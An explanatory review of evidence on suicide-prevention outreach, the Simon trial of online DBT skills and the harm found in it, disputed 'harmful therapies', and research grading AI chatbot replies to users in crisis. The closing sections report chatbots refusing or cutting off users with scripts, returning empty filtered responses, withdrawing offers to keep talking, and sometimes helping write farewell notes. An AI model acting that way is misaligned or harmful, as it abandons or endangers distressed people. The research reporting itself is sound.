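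### A therapy cut down to four skills

The skills came from dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed to teach people to manage intense emotions and tolerate distress. *Brief Interventions via Electronic Health Record Messaging for Population-Based Suicide Prevention* (Whiteside, Richards and Simon, 2021) reports at least four randomized trials in which DBT reduced suicidal behavior. But in one British trial covered by *The Effectiveness of Dialectical Behavior Therapy in Reducing Self‐Directed Violence and Suicidality*, patients got 48 hours of individual therapy and 120 hours of group sessions over 48 weeks, plus phone coaching between sessions. No health system could offer that much treatment to everyone who reports suicidal thoughts.

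Earlier research had suggested that the skills were the part of DBT that did most of the work. The team therefore chose four and put them online:

- Mindfulness means observing one's thoughts and surroundings without judging them.
- Mindfulness of current emotion means noticing the bodily sensations that come with a painful feeling.
- Opposite action means doing the opposite of what a painful emotion urges.
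- Paced breathing means breathing out for longer than one breathes in.

In the pilot version, each skill had a teaching video of five to eight minutes, short clips of people describing how they used the skill, and a one-page exercise. A patient could watch all four teaching videos in about half an hour.

Linehan advised on the program, and people who had been suicidal helped design it and appeared in the videos. *Designing Messaging to Engage Patients in an Online Suicide Prevention Intervention* (Whiteside, Lungu and colleagues, 2014) asked patients with current suicidal thoughts what they thought of possible messages. Patients were most drawn to a program that would make them feel cared for, so the pilot invitation included "We care about you" and ended with "Sending care".

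The pilot went well as a test of whether patients would accept the program. Of the 60 patients invited, 56 opened the message and 26 agreed to take part. Nobody complained, and one participant called an exercise "empowering but also very emotional". But patients like these have roughly a 4% risk of attempting suicide within a year, so the researchers would have expected only two or three attempts among the 60, too few to show whether the program protected patients.

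### How the trial worked

*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for the full trial, led by Gregory Simon, a psychiatrist at Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute. Every week, a computer program searched the records of the participating health systems, eventually four, for adults who had reported on a routine depression questionnaire that thoughts of death or of hurting themselves had bothered them on more than half of the previous 14 days. The program immediately assigned each of these adults at random to one of three groups.

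Patients in the usual care group never heard from the researchers. Patients in the care management group were invited to fill in regular online questionnaires about their suicidal thoughts. A care manager then advised each patient and their doctor on how soon the patient should be seen, which ranged from a month for a low score to two working days for someone with a specific plan. Patients in the skills training group got a link to the four skills. A coach sent them encouragement after each online visit and reminders if they didn't visit.

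Each program's invitation expressed care and concern, explained the program, and made clear that it was voluntary research (Simon and Shortreed, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*). Patients who did not answer got a reminder, then two more rounds of invitations over the next eight weeks. Each program ran for up to a year alongside the patient's normal care.

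The researchers assigned people to groups without asking for consent. They reasoned that a trial limited to people who wanted outreach would not show what would happen if a health system contacted everyone. US rules allow researchers to skip consent only when a study carries minimal risk, and during the ethical review some people worried that the programs might make suicide attempts more likely. The team answered that both programs were based on effective treatments and that patients were only being offered them and could refuse, which was correct but did not settle whether the offer was safe.

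An assistant that suggests paced breathing to every user who mentions suicide resembles the skills program in several ways. In both, a rule selects the recipients, the help is brief and warm, and the technique comes from a therapy that works when patients get all of it. But the program's human coaches wrote to patients who had not approached them, whereas a user normally starts the conversation with an assistant. The assistant can also respond at once to what the user says.

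### What happened to the patients

Simon and his colleagues published the results in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022). They counted self-harm over 18 months using health records and state death records, so they could follow even patients who ignored every message. The participation figures come from Simon and Shortreed.

| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
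|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Ever took part | – | 31% | 39% |
| Took part beyond 3 months | – | 26% | 12% |
| Took part beyond 9 months | – | 17% | 2% |
| Patients who harmed themselves | 162 | 172 | 206 |
| Hazard ratio against usual care | – | 1.07 | 1.29 |
| Range (97.5%) | – | 0.84 to 1.37 | 1.02 to 1.64 |

In the skills group, 206 of 6,227 patients (3.31%) harmed themselves, compared with 162 of 6,187 (2.62%) in the usual care group. The difference of about 0.69 percentage points means one additional person harmed themselves for every 145 offered the program, or about 43 people across the whole skills group. Across all three groups, 45 patients died by self-harm.

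The published percentages are higher than these, apparently because they allow for the patients, more than a quarter of the total, whom the researchers could not follow for the full 18 months. In the abstract, the rate for usual care is 3.27%, the same as for care management, but it is 3.10% in Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) and 3.1% in the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). The lower figure is almost certainly correct, because the published rate in the other two groups is about 1.18 times the raw rate, and multiplying the raw 2.62% for usual care by 1.18 gives 3.1%. With that figure, the difference between skills training and usual care is 0.82 points, or one additional person for every 120 or so. The hazard ratio does not depend on which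 percentage is right.

The researchers used 97.5% ranges instead of the usual 95% because they were testing two programs and wanted to limit the chance of a false positive. The bottom of the range for skills training is just above 1. If the program had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large, in either direction, about one time in fifty. This is better evidence than McCord had for the Cambridge-Somerville boys, because Simon's team named its main outcome and method of analysis in advance and did not pick the result from a long list. But findings that narrowly pass a significance test tend to overestimate the effect, so the true increase may well be smaller than 29%.

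The evidence that the program failed to help is stronger. The team designed the trial to detect a 25% reduction in risk, or a hazard ratio of about 0.75, which is far outside the range.

### Whether the records could mislead

A program can appear to cause self-harm if it only makes self-harm more likely to be recorded. Patients in contact with a coach might have been more willing to go to hospital after hurting themselves, or to admit that an overdose was deliberate. Simon and Shortreed had planned two further analyses to check for this.

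One analysis counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, since people have less choice about seeking care for a severe injury. If the extra cases had appeared only because more people sought care, the gap should have shrunk. Instead, the hazard ratio was 1.34. However, severe cases were rarer, so the confidence interval was wide (0.94 to 1.91), and the result is also compatible with no effect.

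The other analysis added injuries and poisonings that nobody had originally recorded as self-harm, so the result depended less on whether patients admitted their intent. The hazard ratio fell to 1.17, with a range from 0.97 to 1.41. It may have fallen because some of the gap came from patients in the skills group being more open about their intent. It could also have fallen because many of the added injuries were ordinary accidents, which would happen at the same rate in both groups and dilute a real difference. The analysis cannot separate the two explanations.

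The care management group is a more useful check. Its staff had more contact with patients than the skills coaches did, and they repeatedly asked about suicidal thoughts. If contact with the researchers made self-harm more likely to be recorded, the effect should have been at least as large in that group, but its hazard ratio was only 1.07. This explanation is therefore not the most likely one, though it remains possible because the two programs might have changed patients' openness in different ways.

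Asking the patients directly would not have worked, because the usual care group did not know they were in a study, and the answers would have left out anyone who had died or stopped replying.

### Why the offer might have done harm

The NIH Collaboratory, which supported the trial, reported that in both programs, patients who started and then stopped within three months had the highest rate of self-harm. Those who actively declined had the lowest rate, and those who never answered or who stayed longer were in between. According to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, the researchers suggested that some patients may have found such limited help disappointing and become discouraged.

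This idea fits a comment from one pilot participant, who found that the skills helped up to a point, but that past a certain level of terror nothing constructive was possible. Someone who is told that a breathing exercise works, and then finds that it doesn't help at the worst moment, might conclude that they are beyond help.

The pattern is weak evidence, though, because the short-term users may have been worse off from the start, and some may have stopped because they had harmed themselves.

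The caring tone is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since patients in the care management group also got a message expressing concern. But the results don't rule it out as a contributor. The range for care management includes increases of up to 37%, and the trial did not directly compare the two programs. The difference between them, 206 versus 172 cases, could be due to chance.

The coaches' messages after the invitation may matter more. Earlier studies had suggested that brief caring messages could reduce suicide attempts, but the people who got those messages didn't have to do anything. The skills coaches sent reminders and encouraged patients to practice. Before the results came out, Whiteside and her colleagues had noted that nobody knew whether caring messages and encouragement to practice would work together. They had also considered that patients might feel singled out by an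 invitation soon after telling a doctor about suicidal thoughts.

The medical journal JAMA published the trial with an editorial, and later ran a reply to correspondence, *Effect of Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Richards and Boggs, 2022). In the editorial, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon of Columbia University argued that the delivery method may have failed rather than the therapies behind it. This is reasonable, and the trial gives no grounds for doubting full dialectical behavior therapy. But their argument offers little reassurance to anyone planning a similar program, because the delivery method is what makes such a program cheap enough to offer to everyone.

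Simon's team also said that the findings were not a reason to avoid identifying people at risk. In *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention*, the Suicide Prevention Resource Center notes that all the patients had access to specialist mental health care, and that the programs might work differently for people without it. Many users of AI assistants probably lack that access. For them, a few coping skills might be better than nothing, or the disappointment might be worse because they have nowhere else to turn. We can't tell which from this trial, because it included no one without access to specialist care.

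### An alarm that went off and stopped

Before the results were known, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Principles and procedures for data and safety monitoring in pragmatic clinical trials* that either program was unlikely to increase suicide attempts. They still arranged for an independent board to look for signs of harm three times a year.

Most trials of mental health treatment examine each suicide attempt to see whether the treatment might have caused it. Doing so would have revealed little in this trial, because the team expected several hundred attempts regardless of the programs' effects. The researchers also couldn't compare the number of attempts staff heard about in each group, since staff never spoke to the usual care group. They could only check for harm by comparing attempt rates between groups in the health records, which could lag events by three months or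 more.

An ethics committee then ruled that the researchers could not include outcomes for patients who had actively declined a program in their safety checks. Simon and Shortreed recall that this seemed a fair compromise between protecting patients and respecting their wishes. But it made the groups harder to compare, because 22% of the care management group and 13% of the skills group declined, while patients in the usual care group were never asked and so could not decline.

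Leaving out people who decline an offer can make a harmless program look harmful. Suppose researchers offer 1,000 people a program that has no effect, and 30 of them harm themselves, the same number as in a comparison group of 1,000. If 200 people decline the offer and only two of those harm themselves, leaving them out gives 28 cases among 800 people, or 3.5%, against 3% in the comparison group. The rate is higher only because the analysis has removed some of the people at lowest risk.

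At the last safety check, in the spring of 2019, the analysis flagged a possible increase in self-harm. The programmers then added the patients who had declined, under an arrangement the committee had approved. The difference fell below the warning threshold, and the board recommended that the trial continue. The final analysis, which included everyone and used complete records, found that skills training had increased the risk of self-harm.

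Adding the missing patients was still the right decision. But because the data were late and the event was rare, a signal below the threshold was not evidence of safety. Shortreed, the trial's statistician, concluded that safety checks should include everyone randomly assigned, and that a trial like this needs at least two statisticians and direct contact between the research team and its safety board.

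Simon told the NIH Collaboratory that a team cannot know how its messages come across without real-time feedback, and that it should stop contacting people who find the messages unhelpful. An assistant can read the user's reply and change course, but it learns much less from users who close the chat. In the trial, 45% of the patients in the skills group never answered.

### "Did we skip a step?"

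Simon and Shortreed asked other researchers this question when they presented their findings. The trials that had established DBT involved at most a few hundred patients, who wanted treatment and got a lot of it. The outreach trial went straight from those trials to giving thousands of people who had not asked for help a small part of the therapy through a website. It changed the amount of treatment, the range of skills, the setting and the type of patient all at once, so nobody can tell which change removed the therapy's benefit.

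Cost was one reason the team chose an online program. In *SPOT*, a later talk about the trial's origins, Simon said the team hoped to cut the risk of self-harm from 4% to 3%, which would mean reaching 100 people to prevent one case. Hospital care for a case cost around $9,000, so to pay for itself the program could cost at most $90 per person, enough for a website and some messages but not a therapist. The funder had also asked for "bold, innovative, and often risky approaches".

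Simon now describes the assumptions as a chain. People had to engage with the program, engagement had to reduce their suicidal thoughts, and fewer suicidal thoughts had to lead to less self-harm. The pilot had tested only the start of this chain. A study of a few hundred patients could have tested the middle by checking whether the four skills, without the rest of DBT, made suicidal thoughts less frequent in people who had not sought treatment. If they did not, the team could have changed the program before offering it to 6,000 people. The team would still have needed the large trial even if the skills had reduced suicidal thoughts, because a few hundred patients would have produced too few cases of self-harm to reveal a 29% increase.

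## How well claims of harmful therapy have held up

The 29% increase in self-harm in the outreach trial came from a comparison Simon's team had planned in advance, with more than 6,000 patients in each group. Most claims that a therapy hurts people rest on much less evidence. In 2007 the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld of Emory University gathered some of these claims into a list of "potentially harmful therapies". When other researchers rechecked the evidence, two entries held up fairly well and two did not. For most of the rest, the evidence was too thin or mixed to decide.

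### Lilienfeld's list

Therapists often don't notice when their patients get worse. *When therapy causes harm* (Jarrett, 2008) describes a study in which Michael Lambert, a psychologist at Brigham Young University, asked 40 clinicians to predict which of more than 500 patients would end treatment worse off than they started. He told them that about 8% of patients usually do. The clinicians predicted that almost none would get worse, and they identified only about 3% of the patients who did. Lambert's statistical methods identified 85 to 90% of them.

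Counting these patients does not show which therapies cause harm, because some would have got worse anyway, and therapy may even have slowed their decline. Lilienfeld therefore looked at research on particular treatments. His list included debriefing, grief counseling after a normal bereavement, boot camps for badly behaved teenagers, and techniques for recovering supposedly buried memories. It also included two well-known programs for young people. In Scared Straight, prisoners try to frighten teenagers out of crime. In DARE (Drug Abuse Resistance Education), a police officer visits schools to warn pupils about drugs and alcohol.

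Lilienfeld called the list preliminary and expected to revise it. He wanted therapists to avoid treatments that cause harm and to be cautious with those that help some people and hurt others. He chose the entries by reading the studies and judging them himself, without the fixed procedures of a systematic review.

### Four tests of the evidence

In *Potentially harmful therapies*, Williams, Botanov and colleagues (2021) re-examined the trials behind the list. They gathered more than 70 reports and, according to the University of Kansas' *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'*, extracted over 560 statistical results from them.

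They first checked whether the studies had reported their statistics correctly. A reader can often check a published significance level by recalculating it from the test result. They found few errors, but wrote in Scientific American's *Some Psychological Interventions Are More Harmful Than Helpful* that fewer than 20% of the results came with enough information to check.

The second test was power, which is a study's chance of detecting a real effect. Small studies have low power, so they should often find nothing, even when a therapy works or does harm. The third test compared the number of studies that found an effect with the number expected from their power. If 20 studies each have a 40% chance of detecting an effect, about 8 should detect it. If 16 do, researchers have probably left some failures unpublished, or tried several analyses until one showed an effect.

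The last test used a Bayesian index, which compares how well the data fit rival hypotheses, such as that a therapy is harmful or that it has no effect. An ordinary significance test doesn't make this comparison, so a nonsignificant result could mean that the therapy is harmless or that the study was too small to detect harm.

| Treatment | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Debriefing | Harm fairly consistent |
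| Scared Straight | Harm fairly consistent |
| DARE | Harm unlikely, no good evidence of benefit |
| Grief counseling | Harm unlikely, may help |
| Boot camps | Too little data |

Most of the other results were ambiguous. The team also complained that most trials had compared a therapy with no treatment, which can make the therapy look better than it is. That is a fair objection to claims of benefit, but it matters less for claims of harm, where the question is whether people would have been better off without the therapy.

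The claim that debriefing is harmful seems a little too strong. Williams and colleagues found that the harm could be substantial, but this was when they selected effects pessimistically. The worst results come from a few trials of single sessions with injured individuals, and trials of group debriefing have found little effect on PTSD either way. Peter Fonagy, a psychologist at University College London, had already objected in 2008 that the concern rested on just a couple of randomized trials.

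Jarrett cites a 2002 report that linked DARE to more alcohol abuse, perhaps because lessons that covered many drugs at once made drinking and smoking seem minor. The re-check found that the program has very little effect, good or bad. Its main cost is the millions of dollars that schools and governments could have spent on something that worked.

### Scared Straight

Prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey started the original program in the 1970s. Teenagers visited the prison, and the inmates shouted at them and told them stories of rape and murder, often exaggerated. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 young offenders had stayed out of trouble for three months afterward, but the documentary had no comparison group. More than 30 jurisdictions across the United States copied the program. It was very cheap, with one version in Maryland costing less than a dollar per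 participant.

Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, found nine trials that assigned young people to a prison visit or to no program, either at random or by a similar method such as alternation. The trials involved 946 young people, almost all male, according to the Cochrane version of the review, *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*. The reviewers could pool data from seven trials. An odds ratio above 1 means that a larger share of the young people who visited a prison reoffended than of those who had no program.

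| Trial | Reoffended after visit | Reoffended without visit | Odds ratio (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 (1.11–12.67) |
| Illinois, 1979 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 (0.61–3.77) |
| Michigan, 1979 | – | – | 1.05 (0.54–2.07) |
| Virginia, 1981 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 (0.44–2.66) |
| Texas, 1981 | 36% | 28% | 1.48 (0.57–3.83) |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 (1.65–18.02) |
| California, 1983 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 (0.86–5.09) |

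The pooled odds ratio was 1.68 (range 1.20 to 2.36). If 30 in 100 teenagers would reoffend without a visit, which is close to the average for the control groups in the table, about 42 would reoffend after one (range 34 to 50).

Only two of the seven trials found a significant difference, and both have weaknesses. In New Jersey, only eight of the eleven agencies that referred boys had assigned them properly. The 1967 Michigan trial had 60 boys, and its unpublished report is extremely brief. A rough recalculation without these two trials gives an odds ratio of 1.35 (range 0.92 to 1.96), which is compatible with no effect. This is not a better estimate, because it would be unfair to drop trials for their results, but it shows how much the pooled figure depends on two small studies. When Petrosino and colleagues did their own checks, dropping the New Jersey trial and another that had left no-shows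 out of its analysis, the increase in crime remained significant each time.

The other five trials unsurprisingly found no significant results. A trial needs about 500 participants to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 42%, and the largest had 227. The direction of the results is more informative, because all seven odds ratios are above 1, which would happen by chance about once in 128 times if the visits had no effect.

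A later meta-analysis gives a milder picture. Van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency*, included 13 studies with 1,536 participants. Some of these studies were not randomized. They used every follow-up instead of only the first, and counted crimes that young people reported themselves as well as official records. On their scale a positive number means the program helped:

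| Outcome | Standardized difference |
|---|---|
| Attitudes toward delinquency | 0.46 |
| Attitudes toward punishment | 0.35 |
| Delinquency | −0.02 |

On the same scale, the earlier odds ratio of 1.68 would be about −0.29. The two reviews therefore disagree about whether the visits increase crime, though neither found that they reduce it. Van der Put and colleagues also found better results at longer follow-ups, but no significant reduction in delinquency even after more than six months. Confrontational programs did no better or worse than educational ones.

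Self-reports may explain part of the disagreement. Across all outcomes, the average effect was 0.32 in self-reports and −0.06 in official records. In the Texas trial, the boys who had spent time in prison reported less crime than the control group, but court records showed more crime among them. Official records miss many crimes, but teenagers who have just finished an anti-crime program have an obvious reason to underreport their own.

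The prison visits seemed to work when judged by attitudes or opinions. In California, the boys who visited a prison scored better than the control group on all eight measures of attitude, but the police arrested more of them. In Illinois, the participants, parents and teachers surveyed unanimously supported the program, but the researchers advised against continuing it.

### The claim that grief counseling hurts four in ten

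In June 2007 Newsweek said that four in ten bereaved people would have been better off without grief counseling, and attributed the finding to a study from 2000 (quoted in Relias Media's *Timeline*). Two months later, in *What has become of grief counseling?*, Larson and Hoyt (2007) traced the finding to Barry Fortner's unpublished 1999 dissertation. The psychologist Robert Neimeyer had summarized the dissertation in 2000, and later authors usually cited Neimeyer.

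Fortner estimated from ten studies that 38% of counseled clients would have done better in the control group. A trial compares averages and can't show which clients those were, so Fortner used a new statistic, based partly on how widely scores varied in each group, to estimate the share who had deteriorated.

The statistic's main flaw was that it did not account for sampling error. When groups are small, scores will vary more in one group than the other just by chance, and a formula that treats such differences as real can indicate harm where there is none. The American Psychological Association's journal had two statistical experts review the method, which no one had done before it became widely accepted. Larson and Hoyt concluded that the claim had no statistical or empirical basis.

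Fortner then told Larson that a misprint in the dissertation had reversed a sign in the formula. According to Hoyt and Larson's reply to their critics, this explained why the formula had produced nonsense when they tried it on sample data. Correcting the sign did not fix the problem with sampling error.

Bonanno and Lilienfeld (2008), in *Let's Be Realistic*, objected that readers did not know what the two experts had been told or which flaws they had found. They also pointed to two studies of grief counseling with social activities, in which participants did worse on average (an effect of −0.35). Their broader argument, though, was that the benefits of grief counseling are weak. Four meta-analyses had found average effects of 0.11, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.43, all in favor of counseling. With an effect of 0.13, the average counseled person does better than about 55% of the control group, and with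 an effect of 0.43, better than about 67%.

These averages can't rule out harm to some clients, but they give no reason to believe that counseling hurts four in ten. Bonanno and Lilienfeld have better evidence for their argument that most bereaved people don't need counseling. About half have little grief or depression even in the first months, while 10 to 15% have severe and lasting grief. Two trials that selected people with this kind of grief found large benefits from treatment, but someone in that group who had read Newsweek might have decided not to seek it.

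### Does asking about suicide plant the idea?

Many people fear that asking someone about suicide could give them the idea. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018) note in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* that ethics committees, researchers and clinicians have all raised this concern, and warn that excessive caution hinders research on suicide.

In *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005), Gould and colleagues tested whether asking high school students about suicide causes distress or suicidal thoughts. They randomly assigned classes in six New York State schools, with 2,342 students in all, to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, every student took a second survey that included such questions. Of the students who had already answered them, 4.7% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of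 the others, a gap that chance could easily produce. The two groups were also about equally distressed, both right after the first survey and two days later.

Students at higher risk did no worse after being asked about suicide. Depressed students who were asked were less distressed than those who were not, and students who had previously attempted suicide reported fewer suicidal thoughts if they were asked. These may be real benefits, since being asked could be a relief, but subgroup results deserve the same suspicion whether they favor an intervention or count against it.

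The researchers concluded that screening was safe, but one trial with a two-day follow-up could not establish that. A rough calculation, which ignores that they assigned whole classes, puts the difference between 0.8 points lower and 2.4 points higher. The top of that range would be an increase of more than half.

*Impact of screening for risk of suicide* (2011) reports a trial of 443 patients with signs of depression at four general practices in London. Researchers asked some patients about suicidal thoughts and others about health and lifestyle. After 10 to 14 days, the patients asked about suicide had slightly lower odds of feeling that life was not worth living (odds ratio 0.88, range 0.66 to 1.18). The share of them who had thought about taking their own life fell from 22.3% to 14.6% in two weeks, though many might have improved anyway.

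Reviews that combine such studies have reached similar conclusions. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) covers 13 articles and found no significant harm. *What's the harm in asking?* pooled eight studies comparing people who were asked about suicide with people who were not, and found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behavior, self-injury or distress.

The best longer-term evidence comes from the care management group in Simon's outreach trial. Staff repeatedly invited those patients to answer questions about suicidal thoughts, and over 18 months their rate of self-harm was close to that of patients receiving usual care. The program also included other help, so the trial can't isolate the effect of asking about suicidal thoughts.

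This evidence is relevant to the rule in Anthropic's prompt that Claude should avoid safety assessment questions. Fear of planting the idea would be a poor reason for such a rule. One better reason could be doubt about whether a chatbot can respond well to the answer. These trials tested questionnaires and screening by health services, not chatbots.

### What a claim of harm needs

Fonagy argued that a trial used to condemn a therapy should be as rigorous as one used to recommend it, and should show which patients the therapy hurts. Lilienfeld replied that the people who offer a treatment bear the burden of proof.

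Both can be right, because they concern different decisions. A school can drop DARE because it doesn't work, without proof that it does harm. But telling the public that a therapy makes people worse is a factual claim, and a false one can itself do harm, for example by keeping grieving people away from treatment or making doctors afraid to ask patients about suicide. A claim of harm therefore needs the same standard of evidence as a claim of benefit: a randomized comparison with enough people, an outcome chosen in advance, and preferably a second trial that finds the same thing.

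Few of the harms described so far meet all of these criteria, and the better-supported ones range from small to moderate. The pooled estimate for Scared Straight is the largest, at about 12 extra reoffenders per 100 teenagers, but the trials are small and old, and the later review found almost no effect on crime. For single-session debriefing, the clearest result is an increase in PTSD symptoms of a quarter of a standard deviation after 6 to 13 months, and the range around that estimate almost reaches zero. The strongest single trial is of the online coping program, where about 7 or 8 more people harmed themselves per 1,000 offered the program. That absolute effect is small, but a service that offered the program to 100,000 such patients would have about 700 or 800 more people harming themselves.

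## Crisis referrals and refusals

Simon's team counted cases of self-harm, but researchers who study AI assistants have mostly graded the assistants' replies to users who mention suicide. They have found that current models rarely write anything dangerous but often leave out useful steps. Grading replies can't show whether they help or harm users.

A crisis referral points the user to a hotline, an emergency service or a professional. In a refusal, the assistant declines to engage with what the user asked or disclosed. The two often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one upsets people. A professional interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that a crisis number with nothing else could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them". In that case, the refusal to engage may be what upsets people, rather than the referral.

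### From a full reply to silence

The fullest replies acknowledge what the user is feeling, stay on the subject, suggest a suitable person or service and keep the conversation open. Shorter replies express concern in a sentence or two and give a crisis number. The briefest are scripts such as "I can't continue this conversation". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) describes these scripts as typical of what users see when a safety rule is triggered.

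*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, compared 25 models on 718 invented conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side. Each conversation came with a checklist of what a good reply should do, averaging nearly ten items, and the clinicians weighted the items by importance. Three AI models judged the replies, and they agreed with clinicians somewhat more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

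| Type of item | Median model | Best model on that type |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizing the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Useful resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The typical model avoids harm well but is much weaker at calming the user down. The low score for disclaimers may mean little, because the software that drafted the checklists put a disclaimer item in every one.

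Overall scores ranged from 88.4% of the weighted items for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 to 41.2% for Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, and the median model met 71.4%. Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest mainly because it often failed to recognize that the user was in crisis. Muse Spark's typical reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 across the models, and a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a checklist. When the researchers adjusted for length, Muse Spark fell to seventh place. The benchmark doesn't measure whether someone in crisis would read a reply that long.

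One model sometimes returned an empty response, apparently because of a content filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that only checks whether a model avoided saying something harmful would count every empty response as a success.

Newer models seem to be better. In August 2026 the AI evaluator Transluce published the results of more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants released since May 2024. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support much more often than models such as GPT-4o. Apart from their crisis resource banners, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the same models without the app.

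Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. In a few conversations, for instance, models helped write farewell notes, which is the opposite mistake from the one in the invented exchange about the sister's birthday letter. A rule strict enough to catch every farewell note will also catch some birthday letters, so a company has to decide how many mistakes of each kind it will accept.

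### How being turned away might do harm

Tang and colleagues' survey directly measures how people judge refusals, but it is weak evidence that refusals do harm. On a scale where 4 is neutral, the 32 users rated refusals 3.64 on average, and the 21 professionals rated them 4.07. Ratings varied so much within each group that the gap between the two averages could easily be due to chance. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves when seeking support.

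The researchers took their scenarios from news stories and Reddit, where, as they acknowledge, people mostly post bad experiences. If scenarios drawn largely from complaints get roughly neutral ratings, ordinary refusals might rate better. The scenarios also covered much more than suicide. One user had asked where to find meth, and another wanted the chatbot as a romantic partner, so the average ratings reveal little about crisis referrals.

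The interviews better explain how harm could come about. One user felt shame the first time a chatbot told her she was bringing up something inappropriate. A professional thought that someone already hopeless would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another user took the conversation to Gemini after ChatGPT refused to continue. A company that turns someone away can't control where they go next, and they may end up using a less careful service.

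A referral can also irritate people without any sign that it harmed them. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected accounts from people who had used chatbots during a mental health crisis. One complained that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. In all, 16% of respondents went to sleep, which the researchers regard as a modestly good sign because the crisis had at least eased enough for them to do so. An anonymous complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, describes something closer to harm. The writer says that merely describing their past triggers hotline messages, which make them more distressed and angry, though one post can't show how common this is.

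Judd, Vaz and colleagues studied withdrawal more systematically in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in chats with OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data and code are public. Each client sent seven messages, each disclosing a new risk factor for suicide, such as a past attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The therapists checked 829 replies for five features of good practice.

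The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. But it recommended a specific service in only 41% of replies, and invited the client to keep talking in only 14%. These invitations became rarer as the client disclosed more. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. The researchers worry that users would take this as stigma and stop seeking help.

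The design can't show that the disclosures caused the withdrawal. Every message added a risk factor, so the seventh and last message was always the riskiest. The model might have issued fewer invitations in any long conversation, and a conversation of seven harmless messages would have been a good comparison. The model also became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation went on, which doesn't suggest that it was withdrawing. A client who gets no invitation can still type another message, so most of these replies were not refusals in the ordinary sense.

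Ni and Yang call the suspected harm "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They suggest that a user who confides in a chatbot comes to feel safe with it. In their account, when a safety rule suddenly replaces its attentive replies with a script, the user feels rejected, perhaps at the worst moment, and becomes less willing to seek help from anyone. They draw on attachment theory, which describes how people depend on close relationships for security, and on the ethics of psychotherapy, where ending treatment without warning counts as abandonment.

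Their main example is one user's post on the social network RedNote, and they present their claim as a hypothesis for others to test. The hypothesis is reasonable, and one of Tang's interviewees felt he "was losing a friend" when ChatGPT stopped talking to him. But psychotherapists owe their clients continuity partly because they have agreed to treat them, and it isn't clear how much of the harm of a broken therapeutic relationship carries over to a chatbot that a user can reopen a minute later.

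### When help is missing or incomplete

DistressBench drew attention because it seemed to show the opposite failure. Nix (2026) wrote in TIME, in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. The DistressBench paper's central figure is 35.3%, which is easy to misread as the share of users who got no referral.

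It is actually the share of conversations in which a model met every checklist item for recognizing the crisis and then missed at least one item about resources. A reply that gave the 988 number but left out a safety step the clinician had asked for would count. Rein and colleagues checked 200 of these conversations to see what was missing:

| Help offered | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help at any point | 94.5% |
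| Some route in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service | 77.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

If the sample is typical, the models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the crises they recognized (5.5% of 35.3%). The figure is about 6% if only the final reply counts. Generic or incomplete advice was a more common fault.

Even 2% could be a lot of people. OpenAI estimates that 1,500 of every million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent each week. At that rate, about 30 of those 1,500 would get no route to help. The true number could be lower, because the researchers tested the models without the crisis banners that some apps add. It could also be higher, because the 35.3% figure excludes roughly a third of the conversations, in which the models did not fully recognize the crisis.

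The models also fell about as far short of what clinicians wanted when a user was already acting on a plan as when the user was only thinking about it. They may still have replied differently in the two cases, because the checklists were written for each scenario.

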